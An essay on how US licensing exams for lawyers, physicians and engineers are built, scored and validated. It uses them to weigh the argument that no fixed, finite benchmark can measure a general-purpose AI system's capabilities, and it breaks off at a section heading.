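# Professional licensing exams as finite tests of open-ended human competence

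## What licensing exams certify and why they bear on measuring AI

A licensing exam is an exam a person must pass before they can legally practise a profession. In the United States, the states regulate the professions and use these exams to help decide who may work as a lawyer, physician, professional engineer, architect and so on. A candidate answers between about two hundred and a thousand questions over a few days, and may then spend forty years working with clients, patients and bridges that the question writers did not have in mind.

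Strangers trust doctors with their bodies and lawyers with their legal defence partly because of exams that last a few days. This is a little odd, since no one could list everything a doctor or lawyer may have to do. *Open-ended competence* here means the ability to handle a job whose tasks nobody can list in advance.

Some researchers argue that no fixed, finite test set can measure the capabilities of an AI system that people can give any task. If they are right, we need to explain why licensing exams, which are also fixed and finite, seem good enough for surgeons. If these exams turn out to be inadequate for surgeons as well, the researchers have a stronger case than they may have realised.

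### Three American systems

The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) is a two-day exam from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit that writes bar exams for the states. On one day, candidates take the Multistate Bar Examination, which NCBE describes as 200 multiple-choice questions in six hours on seven areas of law. On the other, they write six essays and complete two performance tasks, which are exercises in using basic lawyering skills, according to Southern Methodist University's candidate guide, *Uniform Bar Examination*. The multiple-choice questions count for 50 percent of the score, the essays for 30 percent and the performance tasks for 20 percent, according to The Bar Examiner's *What Is the UBE?*

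The NextGen UBE is replacing this exam. Ten jurisdictions (states and territories) held the first sitting of the new exam in July 2026, and 2,640 people completed it, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). Fifty-two jurisdictions will have adopted the new exam by July 2028, and NCBE's *NextGen Bar Exam Jurisdictions* lists February 2028 as the last sitting of the old one.

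The new bar exam lasts nine hours. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025), which sets how much of the exam goes to each topic and skill, allots 49 percent of the score to 120 multiple-choice questions, 21 percent to six question sets, each based on one fact scenario, and 30 percent to three performance tasks. Twenty of the multiple-choice questions and one of the sets are unscored trials, so 100 multiple-choice questions determine about half of a candidate's score. Some of the question sets cover areas of law that candidates aren't required to know, such as family law until 2028, and supply the necessary statutes and cases. These sets come closer than anything else in these exams to directly testing how someone handles unfamiliar work.

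Medicine uses more questions. The US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three Steps, and USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026) gives approximate question counts for each. Step 1 has 280 multiple-choice questions on the basic sciences. Step 2 has 316 on the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision. Step 3 covers unsupervised practice and takes two days, with 232 questions on the first day, and 180 questions and 13 or 14 simulated cases that the candidate manages on a computer on the second. The three Steps total roughly a thousand questions and 33 hours. Even so, the programme states that no single exam covers every topic in its outline. It aims for comparable coverage across versions of an exam.

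Specialty boards, such as the American Board of Internal Medicine, run separate exams for doctors who have trained in a specialty. Passing one leads to board certification, which is legally voluntary, although many hospitals require it.

Engineers sit two exams, with a stretch of working life between them. The Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam is for students close to graduating and recent graduates; NCEES's *FE Exam*, a page from the council of state engineering boards, lists 110 questions in 5 hours and 20 minutes. The second is the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam, which comes in a version for each branch. The civil engineering version has 80 questions in a nine-hour appointment, and NCEES aims it at people with at least four years of experience. So a civil engineer may reach the point of signing off a bridge after 190 exam questions in all. (Many engineers never answer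 the last 80. As Musselman, Nelson and Phillips (2011), in *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States*, explain, most states let manufacturers and some utilities employ engineers without a licence.)

### What a pass means, and what else a licence takes

Officially, passing a licensing exam shows only that someone is fit to start practising. The Bar Examiner describes the UBE as a test of what every lawyer should be able to demonstrate before getting a licence. NCBE aims the NextGen exam at the competence of a newly licensed lawyer, meaning one in the first three years of practice. For engineers, Musselman and colleagues write of assuring the public of "a minimum level of competence". None of these bodies presents a high score as a sign of an excellent practitioner.

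No state relies on the exam alone. Musselman and colleagues describe engineering licensure as a three-legged stool of education, experience and examination. The standard route is a degree from an accredited programme followed by four years of "progressive" experience, or work of growing complexity, typically under a licensed engineer. Applicants must also have no record of ethical violations. The state board can discipline engineers after licensing, and those it disciplines may lose their licences in other states too.

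In medicine, too, candidates for Step 3 of the USMLE must already hold a medical degree. The USMLE program recommends that they also have finished, or nearly finished, a year of supervised hospital training, which state boards generally require for a licence anyway.

Law relies more heavily on its exam. States that use the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) set their own educational requirements and pass marks, and they investigate each applicant's character and fitness. But most of them require no supervised practice, so a new lawyer can, in principle, pass the exam in July and represent a client alone that winter.

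Nearly all the professionals whose work we can observe have passed the exam, earned the degree and, outside law, spent years under supervision. Licensing boards have since removed some of the worst. If their work is good, it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the exam, so a passing score is hard to interpret as evidence of competence.

### A short vocabulary for judging tests

Arguments about exams and AI benchmarks (standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems) tend to depend on a few terms from the theory of testing.

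*Validity* is how far evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a test score. It belongs to the interpretation, not the test, so a score that is valid for one purpose can be nearly worthless for another. For years, hospitals ranked applicants for training posts by their Step 1 scores. Good evidence that Step 1 separates people who know enough basic science from people who don't would not have justified that ranking, which needed separate evidence.

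*Construct validity* is how far a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of AI benchmarks, traces the idea to psychological tests for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. If fast typists get better marks on bar essays than slow typists who know as much law, part of the score reflects typing speed.

*Reliability* is the share of score differences that would recur if the same people took another sample of questions. If one candidate beats another by ten points, but a new set of questions would have been as likely to reverse their order as to repeat it, the ten points were luck. A highly reliable test can still be a bad one. A tape measure gives almost the same height every time, but height doesn't show whether someone would be a good surgeon.

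An exam's *predictive validity* is how strongly its scores are related to a later outcome, called the *criterion*, which the researcher chooses. The criterion could be deaths among a doctor's patients for a medical exam, or whether the state later disciplines the lawyer for a bar exam. If a researcher found that doctors with high USMLE scores lose fewer patients, that would be evidence of predictive validity against that criterion, but it would not show whether those doctors also listen well.

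### The unmeasurability argument

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue against general-purpose benchmarks by comparing them to a museum in a Sesame Street children's book. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through arbitrary rooms, including one devoted to carrots, until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. The paper argues that adding more tasks to a benchmark will not fix the problem, and that general-purpose capabilities "cannot be adequately embodied in data-defined benchmarks".

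Their examples were benchmarks for image recognition and language understanding, and they deliberately set aside the larger question of artificial general intelligence. Stretched to cover a system that people may give any task, and broken into steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The tasks that people may give a general-purpose AI system are unbounded, and nobody can list them in advance.
2. A test set is finite and fixed.
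3. A score on a finite test set supports a claim about all the tasks only if the tested tasks are a fair sample of them, or if ability carries over from the tested tasks to the rest.
4. For a general-purpose AI system, nobody is entitled to assume either of these.
5. Therefore no score on a fixed, finite test set can measure the capability of such a system.

The first two steps matter less than they seem to. The *task universe* is all the tasks about which a score is meant to support a claim. If an examiner draws 200 questions at random from a task universe and a candidate gets 70 percent of them right, the 95 percent margin of error is a little over six percentage points. The formula is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the proportion correct and $n$ is the number of questions. It doesn't include the size of the universe. An endless universe is therefore no obstacle if someone can draw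 from it at random, so steps 3 and 4 matter most.

Raji and colleagues present fairly damning evidence that two influential benchmarks were poor samples. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) began with an informal survey of colleagues that produced 30 proposals. Its creators cut these to eight or nine tasks, largely for practical reasons such as licensing problems and awkward file formats. In ImageNet, a vast set of labelled photographs, 45 percent of the images came from the United States and about 1 percent each from China and India. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". These examples don't show that a good sample is impossible.

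Recent papers question whether testing a sample of tasks can establish general competence. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) start with systems built for one job, such as scoring credit applications. An evaluator of such a system knows the target and the range of inputs, and can hold back some past cases with known outcomes and count the errors. They argue that a general-purpose model has no defined target or boundary, so the evaluator has nothing definite to sample from. Majumdar (2026) argues formally in *The Relativity of AGI* that general intelligence can be defined only relative to a distribution of tasks (a specification of which tasks come up and how often), and that arbitrarily small changes in that distribution can turn a system that qualifies into one that does not. On this account, the claim that a system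 is generally capable is undefined rather than false, and it becomes meaningful once someone names a distribution.

Evaluators often test an ability such as reasoning in the hope that it will carry over to whatever tasks draw on it, but Wang and colleagues call the link between such abilities and performance on specific real tasks "often quite tenuous". *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. A benchmark measures whether an answer is correct, not how the system arrived at it, and a system can arrive at a correct answer without general intelligence.

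Not everyone accepts step 4. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmarks as a workable substitute for testing every case if the examples are representative enough, but acknowledges that this gets harder as tasks become more open-ended. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) relies on carry-over and tries to measure the abilities underlying benchmark scores.

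In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks less severely than Raji and colleagues do. They think benchmarks remain useful, but that scores can be too high because developers can optimise for any task precise enough to go into a benchmark, or too low because an agent that could do the job may fail when a website requires proof that it is human. They propose observing a system closely as it works through a few long, real tasks. In their first trial, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention by a human. One success is enough to show that a system *can* do something, and the unmeasurability argument does not apply to claims of that kind, although one task is far too small a sample to support broader conclusions.

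### Where the licensing exams come in

The first two steps still seem true if "physician" replaces "general-purpose AI system". No list covers every patient a physician will see, and the USMLE has a finite number of questions. If state boards can still learn something dependable from the exam about how a doctor will treat patients whom no question described, then one of the two routes in step 3 must be open for doctors. Perhaps examiners can sample the work of a profession, since they base their exams on practice analyses, which are surveys of what practitioners do. Or perhaps people who have learned enough medicine to answer a thousand questions have usually learned much more. Either way, doctors' exams would be a working example of a fixed test for open-ended competence, and defenders of step 4 would have to explain why AI is different.

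There are several possible explanations for the difference. One is that the exam may get credit for the training that precedes it. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) points out that people take professional exams in a particular context, such as the end of medical school, so a pass usually implies training that the exam did not itself test. An AI system can now pass the same exam without that history. Another explanation is that exam performance may carry over to practice only in humans. *Position* (2025), which calls for an end to evaluating AI with human tests, argues that examiners calibrate questions on people, and that what a right answer indicates about a person need not hold for a machine. It is also possible that the scores have little to do with the quality of practice even among humans. That would support the unmeasurability argument and be uncomfortable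 for the professions that rely on these exams.

The two claims also differ in scope. A state board needs to decide whether a candidate meets the minimum standard for one profession, and other people have already taught that candidate and will often continue to supervise them. Someone measuring a general-purpose AI system wants to know how capable it is across every kind of work, often before anyone has decided what the system is for. An exam could therefore work well for licensing and still be useless for measuring general AI capability.

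## How a profession is turned into an exam

Examiners try to make a licensing exam a fair sample of a profession's work. They survey practitioners in a practice analysis, turn the results into a blueprint, and then write questions to match it.

### Asking practitioners what they do

The NextGen bar exam grew out of a survey that NCBE ran in 2019. According to NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force*, a task force drafted lists of what new lawyers do, using an older survey, a federal database of occupations, earlier research and online job advertisements. Focus groups of lawyers corrected the lists, and 82 people tested a draft questionnaire. The final questionnaire covered 179 tasks, 77 areas of legal knowledge, 36 skills and personal qualities, and 24 kinds of software.

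Respondents rated each task for frequency, from 1 (about once a year or less) to 4 (weekly or more), and for criticality, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), or marked it as not applicable. A 3 for criticality meant that doing the task well was essential to the lawyer's practice, which is similar to, but not quite the same as, how much harm doing it badly would cause. In NCBE's results, running a billing system and running a trust account, which holds clients' money, both averaged 2.4 for criticality among the new lawyers who did each task.

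The United States has no national register of lawyers, so NCBE could not draw a random sample and instead invited everyone eligible to take its survey. Nearly 31,000 people opened it and 14,846 gave usable ratings. Only 21 percent of these were new lawyers. The rest were experienced lawyers who had worked with new ones, and they described the new lawyers' job as more varied than the new lawyers did. On average, 66 percent of the experienced lawyers said that new lawyers perform a given task, but only 52 percent of the new lawyers said they did. Part of the gap may arise because someone six months into practice hasn't had time to do everything.

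The two groups ranked the tasks almost identically, so NCBE combined their answers. But the gap between the groups affects how many tasks meet a cut-off. As a rule of thumb, NCBE considered a task for the exam if at least half of respondents reported that new lawyers do it. Across all respondents, 133 of the 179 tasks met that threshold. NCBE's table shows that only 86 met it among new lawyers alone, compared with 154 among people who had last worked with a new lawyer more than ten years earlier.

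NCEES, the engineering council, runs similar surveys called professional activities and knowledge studies. In its current survey for nuclear engineering, engineers rate the importance of areas of knowledge (NCEES, 2026). For structural engineering, NCEES asks what a licensed engineer with four to six years of experience must know and do to keep the public safe.

Exam bodies have legal reasons to base their exams on a practice analysis, a study of what people in the profession do. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) recounts *Gulino v. Board of Education*, a New York case in which Black and Hispanic teachers challenged a certification exam as discriminatory. The court ruled against the exam, partly because the company behind it had not started from such an analysis. Years later the court accepted a redesigned exam that was based on one.

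The 179 entries on the list are kinds of task, so the list doesn't itemize every individual task a practitioner might face. "Research case law," for example, covers every question of case law anyone might ask. Examiners can learn from the survey which kinds of work come up and how often, but they can't use it to draw at random from the cases within each kind. Margolis and colleagues note that task lists also break a job into separate visible activities and can miss the thinking that connects them. They prefer surveys that start from the problems practitioners solve and the settings where they solve them, so that communication in an emergency department, say, is a different entry from communication in a clinic.

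### From ratings to a blueprint

Examiners need a rule for turning ratings into numbers of questions, and the choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose an exam for family doctors has 100 questions on three tasks. Doctors rate each task for frequency, from 1 (once a year or less) to 4 (weekly), and for the harm a mistake would do, from 1 to 4. Adjusting blood-pressure medicine gets 4 for frequency and 2 for harm, treating a sore throat gets 4 and 1, and recognising meningitis gets 1 and 4.

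One simple rule is to multiply the two ratings and give each task its share of the total:

$$n_i = 100 \times \frac{f_i h_i}{\sum_j f_j h_j}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of questions on task $i$, $f_i$ is its frequency rating and $h_i$ its harm rating. The products are 8, 4 and 4, which add up to 16, so the tasks get 50, 25 and 25 questions. Other rules give very different exams from the same ratings:

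| Rule | Blood pressure | Sore throat | Meningitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency × harm | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Frequency + harm | 38 | 31 | 31 |
| Harm alone | 29 | 14 | 57 |
| Actual cases per year × harm | 65 | 32 | 3 |
| Frequency × harm, but only for tasks that at least half of doctors perform | 67 | 33 | 0 |

The fourth row assumes 50 cases a year for a weekly task and one for a yearly task. It differs so much from the first because the rating scale understates differences in frequency. A weekly task comes up about fifty times as often as a yearly one, but its rating is only four times as high. Multiplying ratings therefore gives rare tasks a lot of extra weight that nobody decided to give them. The last row assumes that fewer than half of the doctors ever see meningitis. The ratings don't show which rule is right, because that depends on how much ordinary competence the public would give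 up for protection against a rare disaster.

The same thing happens with real ratings. NCBE suggested multiplying a task's criticality by the share of lawyers who perform it, so that tasks done by very few people would not get excessive weight. New lawyers rated running a trust account slightly more critical than researching secondary authorities, such as treatises, by 2.4 to 2.2. But only 22 percent of them run a trust account, while 92 percent research secondary authorities. After multiplication the scores are 0.53 and 2.02, so the trust account gets about a quarter of the weight. Under the rule that at least half must do the task, it gets none. (The separate ethics exam that most states require does cover looking after clients' money.)

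An earlier NCBE survey asked lawyers to rate each task's significance with a single score that combined importance and frequency, according to a summary from NALP, an association of legal careers professionals. A single score is simpler, but each lawyer had to decide how to weigh importance against frequency.

A committee of 17 practising lawyers set the weights for the NextGen exam. NCBE's *Phase 3 Report of the Testing Task Force* (2020) describes how they met online for three days and spent most of the first on orientation. They started with the 136 tasks that had passed the cut-off, with a small allowance for sampling error. They merged nine into others and rejected 24, which left 103 tasks under seven skills. They then weighted the skills by their own judgment, though they could have weighted them equally, at about 14 percent each, or by the number of tasks under each.

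| Skill | Tasks | Weight by number of tasks (%) | Weight the committee chose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 5 | 4.9 | 17.5 |
| Legal writing and drafting | 24 | 23.3 | 14.5 |
| Client counselling and advising | 14 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Issue spotting and evaluation | 7 | 6.8 | 17.5 |
| Investigation and analysis | 17 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Negotiation and dispute resolution | 23 | 22.3 | 11.9 |
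| Client relationship and management | 13 | 12.6 | 9.2 |

Ignoring the task counts was sensible, since the number of tasks under a heading depends on how finely the list is divided. As a result, though, the survey of nearly 15,000 lawyers mainly determined what was eligible for the exam, while 17 lawyers set the proportions. They ran out of time to weight the areas of law, so 15 of them sent in their preferred weights afterwards. The average weights for the 11 areas they kept ranged only from 7 to 11 percent.

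Examiners can also account for rare dangers in scoring. *An empirical evaluation of using domain critical errors in a performance assessment* (2017) describes how the USMLE's scenario-based questions have given extra weight to dangerous errors, including by assigning negative points. A candidate can then lose many points for an error that would badly hurt a patient, even if few questions make it possible.

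### Writing questions and throwing some away

Once an exam has a blueprint, or outline of its content, experts write questions to fit it. For the latest update of the civil engineering exam, according to ENR's *Civil engineer license exam update focuses on specializations*, one panel of engineers designed a survey with a testing expert, a second committee turned the results into an outline, and an in-house team used the outline to write questions.

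Examiners then try the questions out. NCBE planned trials of the NextGen exam with more than 10,500 law students, recent graduates and new lawyers, and promised to pretest every scored question, according to The National Law Review's *New Bar Exam Reflects Demands of Increasingly Complex Legal Industry*. The unscored questions in the live exam serve the same purpose.

Examiners use a trial to calculate each question's *item facility*, the proportion of people who answer it correctly. They also check whether people who did well on the rest of the exam got the question right more often than people who did badly. If the strong candidates did worse, the question is probably ambiguous or has the wrong answer marked as correct, so examiners fix or drop it.

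Examiners have limited use for a question that nearly everyone gets right, because it does little to separate those who should pass from those who should fail. This is a slight problem in a licensing exam, since something every candidate knows may well be something every practitioner needs to know. A larger problem is that statistics from question trials only compare a question with other questions, so questions on a badly chosen topic can do well in trials and have little to do with anyone's work.

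Professions change, so examiners repeat the survey. NCEES does so every six to eight years for each of its exams, according to FBPE, Florida's engineering board. Nuclear News' *Engineers called to take NCEES survey* (2026) carried its latest call for volunteers. NCBE decided not to rely on a job analysis it had completed in 2012 because the profession had changed too much, according to The Bar Examiner's *Testing Task Force Phase 2 Report Preview* (2020). Single questions can go out of date much faster. Margolis and colleagues report that the USMLE reviewed its questions on hormone replacement therapy when guidelines changed in the early 2000s. The test is fixed on the day a candidate sits it, but examiners revise it over the years, some time after the profession has changed.

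### Necessary but not sufficient

Licensing exams aim at minimum competence, and CLEAR's *Licensure Examinations*, a guide from an association of regulators, calls identifying it their sole purpose.

*The Validity of Licensure Examinations* (1982), by the educational testing expert Michael Kane, is the best-known defence of the view that licensing exams should test knowledge and skills that safe practice requires, and that nobody should read the scores as forecasts of how well someone will practise. A fail is better evidence of incompetence than a pass is of competence. A doctor who doesn't know that two common drugs are dangerous together is a risk to patients, however kind and hard-working, but one who does know may still be careless.

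This makes the examiners' job much easier, because they only need to show that practice requires the tested knowledge and that the exam measures it. The practice analysis is meant to establish the first point. They don't need to show that high scorers become better doctors.

In later work, Kane divided the reasoning that leads from a candidate's answers to a licence into four inferences, which Margolis and colleagues use as their framework:

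1. *Scoring*: the marks correctly reflect what the candidate did in the exam.
2. *Generalisation*: the candidate would have done about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. *Extrapolation*: performance on such questions reflects performance in real work.
4. *Decision*: the result justifies granting or refusing a licence.

If any one inference fails, the argument fails. Margolis and colleagues think that exam bodies can usually support the first two by standardising the exam and covering the blueprint with enough questions, but that extrapolation is much harder to support. This matters for the unmeasurability argument because examiners choose questions to represent a pool of possible exam questions, so even perfect sampling supports only the second inference, not extrapolation. Any conclusion about how a candidate would serve a real client also depends on ability carrying over from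 the exam to the work.

Kane gave little weight to studies that compare scores with later performance because he thought the measure of later performance would itself need a validity argument.

Three American organizations, for education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, publish the testing profession's official guidance, the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014). As Margolis and colleagues explain, the Standards distinguish tests that employers use to select or promote people from *credentialing tests*, which include licensing exams and board certification. An employer may need to rank applicants, while a credentialing test only has to show whether someone meets the criteria for practice. Margolis and colleagues add that credentialing scores are not designed to predict success in a job. NCBE cites the Standards to support treating practice analysis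 as the main source of validity evidence for a licensing exam.

Kane's defence depends heavily on the word "necessary", but the bar exam's survey gives it only limited support. NCBE considered an area of law for the exam if at least half of either the new or the experienced lawyers rated it of moderate or high importance. But the questionnaire defined moderate importance as "important but not essential", so an area could have qualified for consideration even if no respondent called it essential. The areas at the top of the list, such as civil procedure and contracts, were rated far above this minimum. It's also unclear how much a practitioner must know by heart. Margolis and colleagues cite a study in which physicians looked something up for about 30 percent of their patients.

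The exam and the licence also cover different things. The exam is for the first three years of practice, but the licence lasts for forty, so the exam can't by itself justify the licence. The bar committee rejected most of its 24 tasks because they were beyond what new lawyers do. One was preparing the record of a case for an appeal, which the licence still allows a new lawyer to do. Margolis and colleagues compare this to a driving licence, which lets a new driver go straight into heavy city traffic, and they think that phrases like "entry level" may mislead people for this reason.

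### What the exams leave out

Marjorie Shultz, a law professor, and Sheldon Zedeck, a psychologist, approached the same profession without having to fit the results into an exam. In *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness* (2011) they reported on a project to find better ways of choosing law students. They interviewed lawyers, judges, academics, students and clients about what makes a lawyer effective, and sorted the answers into 26 factors. They then collected examples of better and worse conduct for each factor and had lawyers rate them, which produced scales that a supervisor could use to judge a colleague. (Researchers in Nevada later used the factors to check whether bar scores go with good lawyering.)

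Some of the 26 factors are familiar from bar exams, including analysis and reasoning, legal research, fact finding and writing. Others include listening, diligence, integrity, managing stress, organising one's own work, seeing the world through other people's eyes, and developing relationships within the profession. By a generous count, the NextGen exam might test a third of the 26.

Kane has a good answer to this comparison, which is that Shultz and Zedeck were looking for what makes lawyers effective, while a licensing exam only has to test for what makes them safe. The exam can leave out skills like networking, because the public doesn't need protection from lawyers who lack them.

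The answer works less well against *Building a Better Bar* (2020), in which Deborah Merritt and Logan Cornett set out to define minimum competence itself. They held 50 focus groups with new lawyers and supervisors, asking what new lawyers actually did and what they had needed to know. From the discussions they drew 12 "building blocks":

- acting professionally and following the rules of professional conduct
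- understanding legal processes and sources of law
- understanding the basic concepts of many subjects
- interpreting legal materials
- interacting effectively with clients
- identifying legal issues
- conducting research
- communicating as a lawyer
- seeing the "big picture" of a client's matter
- managing a workload responsibly
- coping with the stresses of practice
- pursuing self-directed learning

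A written exam can test perhaps half of these fairly directly. It can't test much of how someone copes with workload and stress or behaves with an upset client. Merritt and Cornett concluded that written exams needed other kinds of assessment alongside them, and recommended that candidates complete closely supervised clinical work.

NCBE's own survey covered 36 skills and personal qualities, including nearly all of Shultz and Zedeck's 26, and respondents rated almost all of them moderately or highly critical. Integrity was among the top five. The task force did not consider many of them for the exam because it saw no good way to test them. Testing how well a candidate adapts to pressure and setbacks, for instance, would have required watching the candidate over days, weeks or even months. Feasibility is thus a reason to leave these qualities out, but the survey provides no evidence that new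 lawyers can manage without them.

A second NCBE committee, of 28 educators, examiners, administrators and judges, had to decide how to test the skills in the blueprint. Some members strongly doubted that anyone could measure client counselling, client relationships or negotiation objectively and without bias, although the practising lawyers had given those three skills a third of the total weight for skills.

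The NextGen bar exam tests practical legal skills in writing. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Performance Tasks* describes exercises that give candidates a file of documents and a library of legal materials. Some facts in the file are irrelevant, missing or contradictory, and candidates have to work out the law from the library. This is much closer to practice than recalling rules. But the client exists only on paper, so the tasks don't test whether a candidate can deal with an angry client or draw out important facts the client has left out.

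### The exam with live patients

Medicine used to have an exam, Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS), in which candidates saw twelve actors trained to play patients. They had 15 minutes with each one to ask questions, carry out an examination and explain what might be wrong, and then 10 minutes to write up the visit. The exam was expensive, and most students had to travel to one of a handful of test centres.

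The pandemic stopped the clinical skills exam, the most realistic part of the USMLE, in March 2020. The sponsors, who represent the state medical boards and the organisation that writes the exams, first gave themselves 12 to 18 months to bring back an "appreciably better" version. In January 2021 they abandoned that work and ended the exam permanently (USMLE, 2021). On the programme's podcast, USMLE staff explained that no changes they could finish in time would have improved the exam enough. *Evolution of Clinical Skills Assessment in the USMLE* (2021) also mentions changes in medical training and practice, and the difficulty of delivering a redesigned exam during a pandemic. None of these reasons implies that doctors no longer need to be able to examine a patient.

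Examiners reply that other parts of the system cover what the exam omits. Medical schools watch students with real patients and run their own exams with actors playing patients, and hospitals then supervise new doctors for at least a year. *Sponsors End USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports the view that American students shouldn't have to take two exams that test the same things. The examiners' reply is reasonable, because a supervisor who sees a new doctor every day for a year has far more evidence about bedside manner than an examiner could get from twelve short visits.

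But according to the reply, a passing score does not establish competence to practise. The public relies on the score together with years of observation by teachers and supervisors, and most of that observation is much less standardised than the exam. In the same AAFP article, the organisation's director of medical education said that the quality of the schools' own clinical exams varied.

The reply also seems to conflict with a common argument for licensing exams. Margolis and colleagues describe the worry that schools have financial reasons to keep weak students enrolled, which is why many regulators want an independent check. If regulators can't trust schools to certify students' medical knowledge, it's hard to see why they should trust them to certify that students can talk to patients.

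The reply is weakest in law, where most states require no supervised practice. If neither law school nor the exam tested whether a new lawyer can interview a client, a lack of that skill may not be discovered until the lawyer has a real client.

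## How many questions are enough and where the pass mark falls

Any one set of questions will suit some candidates better than others, so part of every exam score is luck. Examiners estimate the size of that part with *generalizability theory*, a set of statistical methods that the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues brought together in a 1972 book. The theory applies whenever someone watches a person do a few tasks and wants to know how well that person would do on many others.

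### The parts of a score

Take a medical student who sees one simulated patient with kidney disease and gets 6 out of 10. The theory splits her mark into an overall average and four other parts:

$$X_{pt} = \mu + \text{person}_p + \text{task}_t + \text{luck}_{pt} + \text{noise}_{pt}$$

Suppose the average mark across all students and tasks, $\mu$, is 6. One student is strong in general, which adds 1 to her mark on a kidney case. Kidney cases are hard, which takes off 1.5. She spent last month on a kidney ward, which adds 1 here but would add nothing on most other cases. She also slept badly and the examiner missed something she said, which together take off 0.5.

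An examiner who wants to know how good she is in general is looking for the 1 point in the second term. She does know about kidneys after her month on the kidney ward, and that month was lucky only in the sense that another version of the exam might have asked about hearts.

Examiners can't work out these parts from a single mark, but they can use the marks of many students on many tasks to estimate how much each part varies. *Person variance* is how much people differ in their general level. *Task-specific variance* is how much people's marks vary from task to task after accounting for their general level and the difficulty of the tasks. Most exams produce one mark per person per task, so examiners can't separate the luck from the noise and count both as task-specific variance.

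*Multiple tutorial-based assessments* could separate some of the variation in marks by source, because it had more than one mark for each student in each unit of a course. Among 384 first-year medical students, differences in students' general level accounted for 10 percent of the variation. Another 36 percent arose because particular students did well in particular units, and about half had no identified source.

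If all candidates do the same tasks, a hard task lowers everyone's mark equally and doesn't affect their order. The reliability of an exam with $n$ tasks, called the generalizability coefficient, is then

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{person}} + \sigma^2_{\text{task-specific}}/n}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. A coefficient of 0 means that the differences between candidates' scores are all luck, and 1 means that none of them are. Only the task-specific variance shrinks as $n$ grows, because lucky and unlucky tasks tend to cancel out while a person's general level stays the same.

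A single multiple-choice question reveals very little about a candidate, so task-specific variance might be 15 times person variance. For a long performance task, where a candidate makes many decisions, the ratio might be 4.

| Task-specific variance ÷ person variance | Number of tasks | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (short questions) | 1 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 20 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 200 | 0.93 |
| 4 (long performance tasks) | 2 | 0.33 |
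| 4 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 |

To reach a coefficient of 0.90, an exam needs 135 short questions or 36 long tasks, which is nine times the ratio of single-task error variance to person variance in each case. The same questions give a lower coefficient when the candidates are more alike, because person variance is smaller.

Difficulty matters when the pass mark is fixed, because an unusually hard set of tasks makes everyone more likely to fail. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from an association of testing specialists, gives an example with three tasks and two raters in which the coefficient is 0.74 for comparing people with each other but only 0.68 for comparing them with a fixed standard. Bar examiners deal with this by *equating*, or adjusting scores for differences in difficulty between versions of an exam. According to The Bar Examiner's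 *Testing Basics*, NCBE equates the multiple-choice part and then scales the written parts to it.

### Why the size of the job doesn't matter

Like the formula for the margin of error, the formula for the coefficient leaves out the size of the task universe. Suppose a job had 1,000 tasks and examiners drew 200 of them at random. With a ratio of 15, the coefficient would be about 0.94, slightly higher than in the table because the examiners would have tested a fifth of the job. For a job with a million tasks, or an unlimited number, it would be 0.93. The unlimited task universe that the unmeasurability argument starts from therefore lowers the coefficient by about 0.01 compared with the 1,000-task job.

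The variety of the tasks matters much more. If people who are excellent at one part of a job are often hopeless at another, the ratio rises, and the number of tasks needed rises in proportion. With a ratio of 150, examiners would need 1,350 tasks to reach 0.90, which would make the exam very long but still finite.

All of this holds only if the examiners can say which tasks belong to the universe and sample fairly from it. *Generalizability Theory*, a set of course notes, explains that the theory normally treats the tasks on a test as a random sample from a larger population. If people will always face the same tasks and nobody wants to draw conclusions about other tasks, the tasks count as fixed, and the score describes only those tasks.

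Licensing exams don't quite meet the conditions, because examiners work from a blueprint and don't sample real cases. A coefficient of 0.93 therefore supports what Kane called generalisation, from one set of exam questions to another, but not extrapolation to real work. (For a general-purpose AI system even the first condition is in dispute.)

If an exam never samples some skill, adding questions doesn't help at all. Suppose that 70 percent of a lawyer's tasks are written and 30 percent are interviews with clients, and that one candidate handles 85 percent of the written tasks well but only 50 percent of the interviews. Her true level across the job is

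$$0.7 \times 85 + 0.3 \times 50 = 74.5$$

An exam of only written tasks will score the candidate at about 85. Increasing the number of questions from 200 to 20,000 reduces the margin of error from about 5 points either way to about half a point, but the estimate is still 10.5 points too high, so the extra questions only make examiners more confident in the wrong number. They can't detect this error from the coefficient, because they calculate it from the written tasks alone.

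A random sample of tasks can also miss rare emergencies. If one task in 10,000 is an emergency in which a mistake kills someone, a sample of 200 tasks has about a 2 percent chance of including one. This is a reason to weight an exam blueprint by harm as well as frequency, although the score then no longer estimates performance on an ordinary day.

### How doctors turned out to be inconsistent

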